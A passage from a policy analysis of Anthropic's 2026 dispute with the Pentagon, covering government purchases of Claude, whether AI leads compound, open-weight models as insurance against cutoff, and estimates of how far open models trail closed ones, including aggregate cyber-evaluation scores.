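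Other parts of the government could also buy Claude. On 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The agreement gives federal, state, local and tribal bodies 40 per cent off the price of Claude when they pay by usage, with no minimum purchase. According to Business Today, Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the US government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the discount, the government would be paying $1.5 billion for usage that costs $2.5 billion at list price. That payment would be more than seven times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. But this figure depends on Anthropic's forecast of its own sales, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to buy Claude.

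Anthropic says about 500 American government organisations use Claude. By its count, weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February, and use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has independently verified these figures. During that time federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user, under an offer due to end on 31 October, so the growth is weak evidence of what they will pay at the new prices. It does suggest that many civilian officials were happy to use Claude while the Pentagon was removing it.

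In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. The sale came to 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares the underwriters chose to buy, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Those shares sold for about $93.5 billion in total, of which roughly $2 billion was for shares the founders sold. WGCU reports that the prospectus also described plans for private sales of $26 billion in shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion even though a federal appeals court had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations two months earlier.

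Anthropic claims the dispute has lost it billions of dollars in business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. The claim is plausible in principle, because a supply-chain-risk designation also affects what defence contractors may use, and they can spend far more on AI than the Pentagon spent on Claude. But Anthropic is in litigation over the designation and has a strong incentive to make the damage look large. If the claim is roughly right, the government's power to drive away other customers weakened Anthropic's position far more than losing the Pentagon's business did.

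Anthropic's stock-market listing may have given officials another way to hurt the company. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. The next day Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and before the market opened the shares were trading at around $87, according to Freedom Bunker. They had already been falling, and technology shares had done badly for weeks, so his remarks may have had little to do with the drop. But Anthropic's managers now answer to public shareholders, some of whom may care more about a dispute with the government than earlier investors did.

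### Whether a lead grows by itself

Ball argues that a lead makes the next lead easier to win, which would give a developer more lasting power. The company with the best model collects more data and earns more, which pays for more computing power and attracts better researchers. Its researchers also use the model to help build the next one, so they work faster than researchers elsewhere. In his conversation with Lambert on Interconnects, Ball called these "compounding benefits" and expected the American developers to pull well ahead of the open ones over the next five years.

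He also imagines AI companies whose models design their own successors, chips and data centres. A customer would then be paying for a whole industrial system built around the model. An open-weight developer couldn't match this by releasing weights, however good they were.

A lead grows only if the leader improves faster than its rivals. Suppose two developers start level, and the longest task each developer's model can complete doubles in length every six months. If a head start in AI-assisted research lets one of them double every five months instead, then after two years its model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's, and the rival is nearly five months behind. After four years the tasks are three times as long and the rival is nearly ten months behind. A small difference in speed therefore produces a large lead only if it lasts.

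Lambert agrees that the advantages compound but is puzzled that they haven't had more effect. He guesses that the three leading American companies spend ten times as much as the Chinese developers, yet he says "you only get like a little bit better model". Ball answers that the true gap may be larger than it looks, because developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks people use to compare them.

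Lambert also expects a ceiling on what AI can add to research. He says a researcher gains hugely from going from no software engineers to the equivalent of a hundred, but would find it hard to make good use of ten thousand. If he is right, a rival with a good enough AI research assistant can keep pace with a leader that has a better one.

Most of their discussion concerns American closed models and Chinese open ones. The argument helps Anthropic less in a dispute with the Pentagon, because OpenAI and Google also have enormous computing power and models that help with research. If the three companies' advantages compound at about the same rate, all three will pull ahead of open models, and the Pentagon can still switch among them.

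### How long a lead lasts

Leads among the closed developers seem to be short. WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck since Claude appeared in early 2023. Anthropic's lead in cyber operations may also have been brief. When the first reports of the NSA's offensive work appeared, TechRepublic wrote that Mythos had far greater cyber capabilities than any model on the market. By late August, a New York Times article, read in translation, referred to Mythos "and its AI equivalents". If both were right, Mythos was unmatched for less than five months, though neither publication tested the models and "equivalents" is a loose word.

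Banning a developer costs less when the lead passes from one developer to another. In the earlier example, the best model does work worth $10 million a month for a department, and the second best does work worth $9 million. Leaving aside the cost of switching, banning a developer that always has the best model costs the department $12 million a year. If four developers each lead for three months a year, banning one costs only $3 million a year, because another developer has the best model for the other nine months.

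The result changes if the leading model can do something the others can't. Suppose the second-best model can barely do the work and is worth only $2 million a month. The same three months then cost $24 million, twice the cost of going without a model whose lead is slight but permanent. An intelligence agency might care even more about those months, since a rival could get into its networks during that time.

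However, a developer can't count on being ahead when it needs to be. Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon began in February, before Mythos appeared. The dispute was still in court in November, and by then newspapers had been writing about equivalents to Mythos for three months. To keep its bargaining power through a dispute that long, a developer has to keep regaining the lead or find a customer that can't wait for the developer's rivals to catch up.

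## The case that open weights are insurance for later

Dean Ball expects American closed models to pull well ahead of open ones over the next five years. He still thinks the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic will help open-weight models in the long run, because people who have watched a government and a developer fight over a closed model will want one that neither can take away. Nathan Lambert wrote in his introduction to their March conversation on Interconnects that the dispute pointed to open models as the stable arrangement for powerful institutions in five to ten years.

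Neither man claimed that an open model could replace Claude in 2026. Their argument depends on someone continuing to publish good weights until governments need them.

### What the insurance covers

Ball first wanted this insurance for citizens. He went into AI policy because he expected people to depend on advanced AI for their daily lives and their speech. He also expected governments to want control of it, partly for genuine security reasons and partly to protect their own power. In the fight over that control, he said, "open weight is the insurance policy".

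Open weights protect whoever holds a copy. A citizen can keep using a downloaded model after her government has forced its developer to cut her off, and a ministry can keep using the same model after the developer has refused its terms. Ball thought many American companies would now want this protection too. The government can regulate a company's commercial relationship with a closed developer, as it did with defence contractors that used Claude.

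Ball expects the gap to widen before it narrows because he has seen this pattern in other technologies. While a product is improving quickly, a company that makes all the parts itself usually does best. Once the product is good enough for most people, rivals who assemble it from separate parts can catch up. His example was the iPhone, which used to feel much better every year and now seems good enough to most people. Lambert replied that no other company sells a phone nearly as good. A closed model might likewise stop improving and still be impossible for outsiders to rebuild.

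Ball's pattern may hold for an office that summarises diplomatic cables. It fits less well for an office that searches for software flaws, because how capable a model that office needs depends on how capable its enemies' models are.

Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models. In June he said he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. His start date was 6 July, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), a notice from FAI, the think tank where he had worked. He made his March argument before he had the job, and it ran against his future employer's interests, which makes it somewhat more persuasive. His later remarks need more caution. In July he said the Trump administration would eventually decide that its "best strategy" was to make Chinese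 models legally risky to use. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball wanted rules that would favour OpenAI, and Ball answered that he hadn't been recommending the idea. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, whose department was using OpenAI to help replace Claude, called Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot".

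### When the order comes from Washington

The Pentagon can lose access to a closed American model if the developer refuses its terms. A ministry in another country can lose access for the same reason, or because the US government orders the developer to stop supplying it. Buying from several American developers protects the ministry only against a refusal by one of them.

Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of refusing the ministry in a given year, independently of the others, and the US government has a 3 per cent chance of cutting off every American model at once. With one supplier, the ministry has about an 8 per cent chance of losing access that year. With four suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is less than one in 100,000, but the 3 per cent chance of a US cutoff remains. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such cutoff is about 26 per cent. The Pentagon doesn't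 face that risk, so Michael's plan of keeping several closed suppliers works better for him than it would for a foreign defence minister.

The risk became much easier to imagine in June 2026. After the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A foreign customer that switched to OpenAI after losing Fable would still have depended on the same officials.

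Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, argued in a letter that month that the episode would push other countries towards open models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026) described two displays of power within two weeks. Anthropic first limited how developers could use Fable 5 to build competing language models, and initially weakened the model's answers to such users without telling them. Then the US government cut off foreigners altogether. Ng expected other countries to seek alternatives, as countries usually do when a supplier threatens them. China's chip industry progressed slowly for decades and sped up once the United States restricted its access to chips. American efforts to find other sources of rare-earth minerals sped up after China threatened the supply.

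Both of Ng's examples are new efforts, and he admits that their success "remains to be seen." He says officials in many capitals are discussing how to secure access to AI, but he doesn't name a government that changed its plans because of the June controls. His letter is therefore good evidence of alarm but weaker evidence of switching.

Some governments had started earlier. The United Arab Emirates supports open models through an institute tied to its university system, and Switzerland has paid for a public model called Apertus. Lambert thought the Swiss project was doing a good job despite losing time to staff turnover and the difficulty of working as a consortium. He also thought that countries outside the frontier would have to release their models openly, because a weaker closed model gives its owner little power. Presumably few foreigners would pay for such a model, but they might adopt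 a free one.

Reflection AI, a New York company that publishes its weights, joined a deal to build sovereign AI in South Korea, meaning AI that the country controls. The US government brokered the deal and wants more like it, to keep Chinese models from spreading, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. If South Korea ends up running Reflection's weights on its own machines, a later US administration could not withdraw them the way Fable 5 was withdrawn. South Korea would still depend on an American company for the next version.

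This insurance would also depend on American chips. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Brazil was Ball's example of a country that feared losing American models in a quarrel with an American president. A Brazilian ministry can download an open model without permission, but it may now need Washington's approval for new chips to run it. Chips it already owns will keep working, so a government that wants this insurance should buy the hardware before a quarrel starts.

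Ball wants open weights as a fallback for people who normally use better models. At a summit in India, he heard people say that the country would run its economy on open models below the frontier, and he thought this was a bad bet even for a country short of money.

### Who pays for free weights

The publisher of an open-weight model pays to train it and then gives away the weights. Anyone with enough machines can run the model or sell access to it, so the publisher can't charge much more than its competitors do for hosting the same model.

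Some companies can still gain from free models, because people who run them need chips and cloud services. A chipmaker, for example, might fund free models to sell more chips. This is called commoditising a complement, a product that customers use together with yours. Lambert doubts that this strategy can support models at the frontier, because no company has ever given away a complement that cost a trillion dollars. That figure fits the industry's spending on data centres better than the cost of any single model, but his point applies to smaller sums too, because a company's shareholders will tolerate a free product only while it costs much less than it brings in.

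Reflection is the clearest American test. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October. The company used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks on one stage of training, in which the model attempted tasks and a grader scored its attempts. That is roughly 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, this stage alone would have cost about $35 million, a third of the annual budget of AI2, Lambert's institute.

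Reflection has raised about $4.7 billion from investors including Nvidia and signed contracts worth more than $7 billion for computing power until 2029, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). The contracts come to roughly $2 billion a year, twenty times AI2's budget. They exceed the money Reflection has raised, so it will need revenue or new investors to pay for them. Nvidia has a reason to help because the contracts are for its chips.

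Lambert was pessimistic about this kind of company in March. He described the plan as building an excellent model, releasing it and earning money by installing it on customers' own machines. A closed developer can sell the same service if it protects its weights, as Anthropic did when it supplied Claude to the Pentagon through partners. Reflection therefore has to give away its main asset, the model, and still compete with closed developers for customers.

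Ball and Lambert discussed other possible funders, including a billionaire or a group of large companies that can't afford frontier models of their own but could share the cost. Ball added sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. He said the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a global consortium is inevitable, though Ball has always doubted it and would dislike the result. Governments have a better reason to pay than most investors because they would get the insurance as well as any profit. But published weights are free to everyone, so each government would also get the insurance if another country paid, which gives it a reason to wait.

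Ball's own proposal was to make computing power cheaper through a market where developers could buy it immediately or at an agreed price for a future date, as they can with electricity. He thought this would help developers who don't have trillions of dollars, without removing the advantage of those who do.

### Which developers still publish their best models

The leading American developers sell mainly closed models. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, which Lambert said was hard to use at launch but later became one of the most popular models ever. A closed developer can release an open model without losing many customers if that model is too weak to compete with its main product. But such a model is less useful to a government that wants a credible alternative to the main product.

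For most of the past two years, Chinese developers were more willing to release their models' weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in August after security reviews. On 16 November, however, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had opened its earlier flagships. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon and said Qwen4-Max had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on coding tests.

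One closed release doesn't establish a trend, but this one matters because Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. If Alibaba keeps to the new arrangement, it will be closer to the American practice of selling the best model and giving away lesser ones. Alibaba may have kept the model closed for commercial reasons, out of fear of misuse, or because of export rules that China's government had proposed a month earlier.

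Chinese developers have also been removing abilities from models before releasing them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models. Those skills are close to the ones that made Mythos valuable to the NSA, so a government that counted on open weights to replace a model like Mythos could find that they lacked the skills it wanted.

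Lambert wrote in July that Microsoft and Meta had business reasons to release a strong American open model and should do so as soon as possible, though he had less faith in Meta under its new leadership. The Pentagon needs such a model more than most customers because it has blocked its employees from using Chinese AI. It signed an agreement with Reflection in May, five months before Reflection published anything. Reflection's Beam model trailed the leading Chinese open models on coding tests, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

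### The American ban that hasn't come

Lambert also feared that the US government would stop the supply of open-weight models. In *6 months to live for open models*, an essay published on 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted that the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay those clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. He expected an open model to match Mythos soon and officials to panic when it did. He also accused Anthropic of leading a campaign against Chinese developers over distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He argued that a ban would make Anthropic's business safer and that no rich company's profits depended on defending open models.

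Some rich companies did speak up for open source. On 28 July, Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* on an open letter supporting it from Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and asked whether the companies meant it. That doubt was reasonable for OpenAI, because six days earlier Axios (2026) had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, although OpenAI's spokesperson said in that story that China's progress was no argument against openness.

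The White House's AI framework, finished in early August, sets up voluntary government reviews of closed models before release and says it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed companies controlling AI more than it feared Chinese competition. If he is right, some American officials already value open weights as a check on developers like Anthropic.

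The framework didn't settle what to do about Chinese models. Officials had considered putting their developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have barred American access without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had not done so and were relying on narrower measures, such as bans on official purchases. Lambert's six-month window runs until January 2027, so his prediction could still come true, but the August framework makes a general ban look less likely than it did in July.

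Washington has instead made it harder for Chinese developers to build their next models. Under the November rule that also covers Brazil, chip suppliers need permission to sell to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Reflection used about thirty times that number for one stage of training Beam, though the chips may not be directly comparable. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two measures as a clampdown on tactics Chinese developers have long relied on.

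### The Chinese controls that might

A ban in the United States would mostly hurt American users because, as Lambert pointed out, people elsewhere could keep downloading Chinese models. Chinese export controls could stop the weights from leaving China, which would be worse for foreign governments.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of the strongest models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need one if it met any of three tests:

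- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten best on some recognised measure

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the amount that test requires. Four models met the second, including Kimi K3. Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, meets it too. The third test is the vaguest and could cover the most models. An open model good enough to alarm an American developer would probably rank in the top ten on at least one list.

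The proposal may be much milder in practice. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that it exempts weights that are already public and that open-source releases may qualify for automatic authorisation. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the plan in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that filing the paperwork will in effect bring immediate approval. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December.

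Even an automatic licensing system would give Beijing a new power to refuse licences later. Akin also notes that the controls would cover running a restricted model on infrastructure abroad, but not foreigners' use of the same model through a Chinese company's online service. If China refused licences, foreign governments could still use its best models, but only through services that China could cut off. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that the controls, if finalised, could leave Indian businesses unsure about future releases of the Chinese models they use.

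### Why a downloaded model loses its force as a threat

An open-weight model on a ministry's own machines will keep doing the work it could do on the day it was downloaded. But the ministry's threat to leave a developer depends on how that copy compares with the developer's current model, which keeps improving.

Suppose the developer's model does work worth $10 million a month for a ministry, and a downloaded open model would do $8 million worth of the same work. The developer forbids another use that the ministry values at $4 million a month, and the open model can be used for it. Both models cost the same to run. The monthly value of the closed model's work then rises by $3 million each year, while the downloaded model stays as it is.

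| Value per month | At download | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model, without the forbidden use | $10 million | $13 million | $16 million |
| Downloaded model, with the forbidden use | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Gain or loss from leaving | +$2 million | −$1 million | −$4 million |

At first the ministry would gain by leaving, so the developer has to take its threat seriously. After eight months leaving and staying are worth the same, and from then on leaving would make the ministry worse off. The developer can work this out too, so the downloaded model loses its value as a bargaining threat. It keeps all its value as protection against a cut-off, because if the developer or the US government cut the ministry off after two years, the model would still provide $12 million of work a month instead of nothing.

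In some jobs, the old copy will also become worse at protecting the ministry. It has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies the documents, and it may miss software flaws that an enemy's newer model can find. Lambert says that companies building products on open models also count on those models continuing to improve. A ministry can retrain its copy if it has the staff and computing power. Otherwise it has to replace the copy with a better one every year or so, which requires a developer that still releases the weights of its best models and a government that allows the release.

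## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The weaker a downloaded model is when a government installs it, the sooner it stops being a credible alternative. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. But the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and the Pentagon could not use them because it had blocked Chinese AI. The American open-weight models it could use were further behind.

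### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding how much earlier a closed model first scored as well on the same tests. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

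The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Strong open models appear every few months, and between releases the lag grows by a day every day. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks these lags, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, but it was 93 days behind, although neither score had changed. Measuring only on release days therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

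### Four estimates from 2026

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lagged the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

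Edwards and Emberson used a lenient test for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

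CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a longer lag. In an evaluation published on 1 May, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The model looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI committed to its own tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, which would have made them hard to train for.

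The gap varied widely between subjects. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also fitted a statistical model that places every AI model on one scale of ability. On that scale, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

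CAISI also reported that the American lead was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned this, because an independent index showed a roughly constant gap and because CAISI probably has a political agenda. A government centre could well favour evidence of an American lead, but CAISI published its scores for each test, and the large differences on unfamiliar tasks are hard to attribute to its wording.

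The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. In July its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

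DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on the network test, a longer lag than the headline range suggests. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading cyber model even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection deserves less trust than Mozilla's estimate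 of the current lag, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and Epoch's estimates of the lag have grown slightly, from three months to four.

### From months to points

A less capable substitute can do less of a ministry's work, so the ministry needs to know how much performance a lag in months represents. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag equals about 5 points.

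Edwards and Emberson measured the gap directly at 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the difference between 5 and 8 points probably comes from their lenient test for catching up. Under the stricter test, the lag was six months, which converts to 7.5 points.

The gap in points equals the frontier's rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so a constant lag produces a larger gap when progress speeds up. Suppose open models always stay six months behind. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, they trail by 7.5 points. If it speeds up to 30 points a year, they will trail by 15 points after six months at the new speed, even though their developers copy each advance as quickly as before.

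In cyber operations, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

After Kimi K3's release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American testing centres published much weaker results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76 per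 cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The difference was greatest at the hardest stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could be dangerous to a small, badly defended company. The testers called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

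An office that builds websites might therefore have lost nothing by switching to Kimi K3 in July, but an agency that wanted to break into well-protected software would have lost most of what Mythos offered.

### How the gap moved on one index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, publishes a widely used index of general ability. On 16 June, the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60 points and the best open-weight models scored 44. GLM-5.2 then came out, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded its score as 51 the next day. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 three points below Fable 5. The September scores come from a company post reproduced by The Code.

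| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 4.1 | Fable 5 (60) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 (44) | 16 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Fable 5 (60) | GLM-5.2 (51) | 9 |
| September | 4.3 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (44) | 9 |

One release cut the gap by almost half overnight. The June export controls had made Fable 5 unavailable on both dates, so the best closed model customers could use was Opus 4.8, which scored 56 points, five more than GLM-5.2.

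The gap was wider in September partly because of new closed models and partly because the tests had changed. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were three points apart in July but six points apart on version 4.3, where they scored 50 and 44. A government that wrote a maximum acceptable gap into its plans would need to specify the index and version.

Artificial Analysis has since given Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on version 5.0.1 of its index. Kimi K3 scored two points lower, but the scores aren't comparable because the versions use different tests. The latest version gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis's published method. Raschka avoids the problem by scoring every model on one fixed index. Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index by 368 to 337 in December, HeadTopics reports.

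### The best model a government may use

A model that a ministry may not install does not strengthen its bargaining position, however good the model is. The Pentagon has blocked Chinese AI, which rules out its use of the models behind nearly every estimate above. Zhou reported that the US government had not banned these models in general by mid-October, so an American company could still build a product on Kimi K3.

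Epoch AI published scores in May that allow a comparison between Claude and several possible replacements on the same index.

| Model | Type | Released | Score | Compared with Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed, American | April 2026 | 159.4 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed, American | February 2026 | 156.6 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed, American | April 2026 | 156.2 | – |
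| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight, Chinese | April 2026 | 151.6 | −4.6 |
| Grok 4 | Closed, American | July 2025 | 147.4 | −8.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight, American | August 2025 | 140.8 | −15.4 |

The top three scores are too uncertain to rank. The Pentagon could replace Opus 4.7 with a closed model from OpenAI or Google without a measurable loss in general ability.

The Pentagon would have lost much more by switching to an open-weight model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 15 points below Claude, more than three times the gap facing a government that could use Kimi K2.6. Closed models had passed gpt-oss-120b's score by December 2024, so by the end of May it was more than 17 months behind the frontier. Google had released a newer open-weight model, Gemma 4, in April, but Epoch had not yet scored it.

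The Pentagon accepted xAI's Grok as one of its replacements for Claude, even though Grok 4 scored below the best Chinese open model. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because Grok 4 was almost a year old by then. In July, Artificial Analysis tested newer models on coding, each inside a coding tool, and Grok 4.5 scored 76, one point behind Fable 5 and four behind the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Pentagon's choice still suggests that officials care about permission and control as well as scores.

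American open models have improved since May but, like Reflection's Beam, still trail the best Chinese ones. Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at its release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. An earlier American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024.

The US government also made the rule that blocks Chinese models, and could change it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud for its evaluation, so the government already knows how to operate one. If every American developer refused a use that the Pentagon considered vital, officials could allow an exception much faster than they could train a new model. They would have to accept the security risks that led them to block Chinese AI, and the model would have to be good enough at the task.

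The gap is smaller for governments that don't bar the use of Chinese open-weight models. A ministry in Brazil or India that is allowed to use them can compare the best one directly with the American model it might lose.

### What it costs to run a large open model

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, far more than one chip can hold. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for regular service. Mozilla's configuration uses 64 chips or more.

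At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, running eight chips all year would cost about $350,000, and running 64 would cost $2.8 million. Lambert's figure of $36 million a year was for a much larger installation, with about 640 chips if each machine holds the usual eight. The number of chips a ministry needs depends on how many people use the model at once. Chips on a classified network also cost more to install and guard than rented ones, and some governments would struggle to buy them at all.

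Smaller models are easier to run but much weaker. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of its chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. At the time, the best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader. For an embassy or a ship with room for one server, limited hardware could matter more than the lag in open-model research.

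Open models also aren't always cheaper per task. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of one test task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. It put Grok 4.5 at $0.31, a third of Kimi K3's cost, and the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04. These are prices on public services, which a ministry couldn't use for secret documents, but they show that the best open models now need a lot of computing power for each answer.

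### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

Developers of open models may train harder for public tests. Edwards and Emberson give this as one reason their estimate of the gap may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives the eight months that CAISI found with partly private tests, but this may be a coincidence, because CAISI also used a different method and looked at a different model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on an unusual test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

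Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could also make open models look better than they are. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer that distilled them would get plenty of ordinary code but few working attacks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. If that is correct, a good score in general coding is poor evidence that a distilled model can do an intelligence agency's more specialised work.

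Closed developers also withhold some of their best models from general release, and Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public results. Most customers can ignore models they can't buy, but the NSA had Mythos Preview, so the gap between that model and the open-weight models it could download was larger than a public index would indicate.

The tools around a model are another source of error in measuring the gap. CAISI gave every model the same basic harness to make the comparison fair. In practice, closed developers often supply customers with tools built for their models, while a ministry using open weights has to find or build its own. Mozilla reported that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7 on a coding test when both used the same harness. An office that moved from Anthropic's own tools to a poor in-house system could lose much more than a point.

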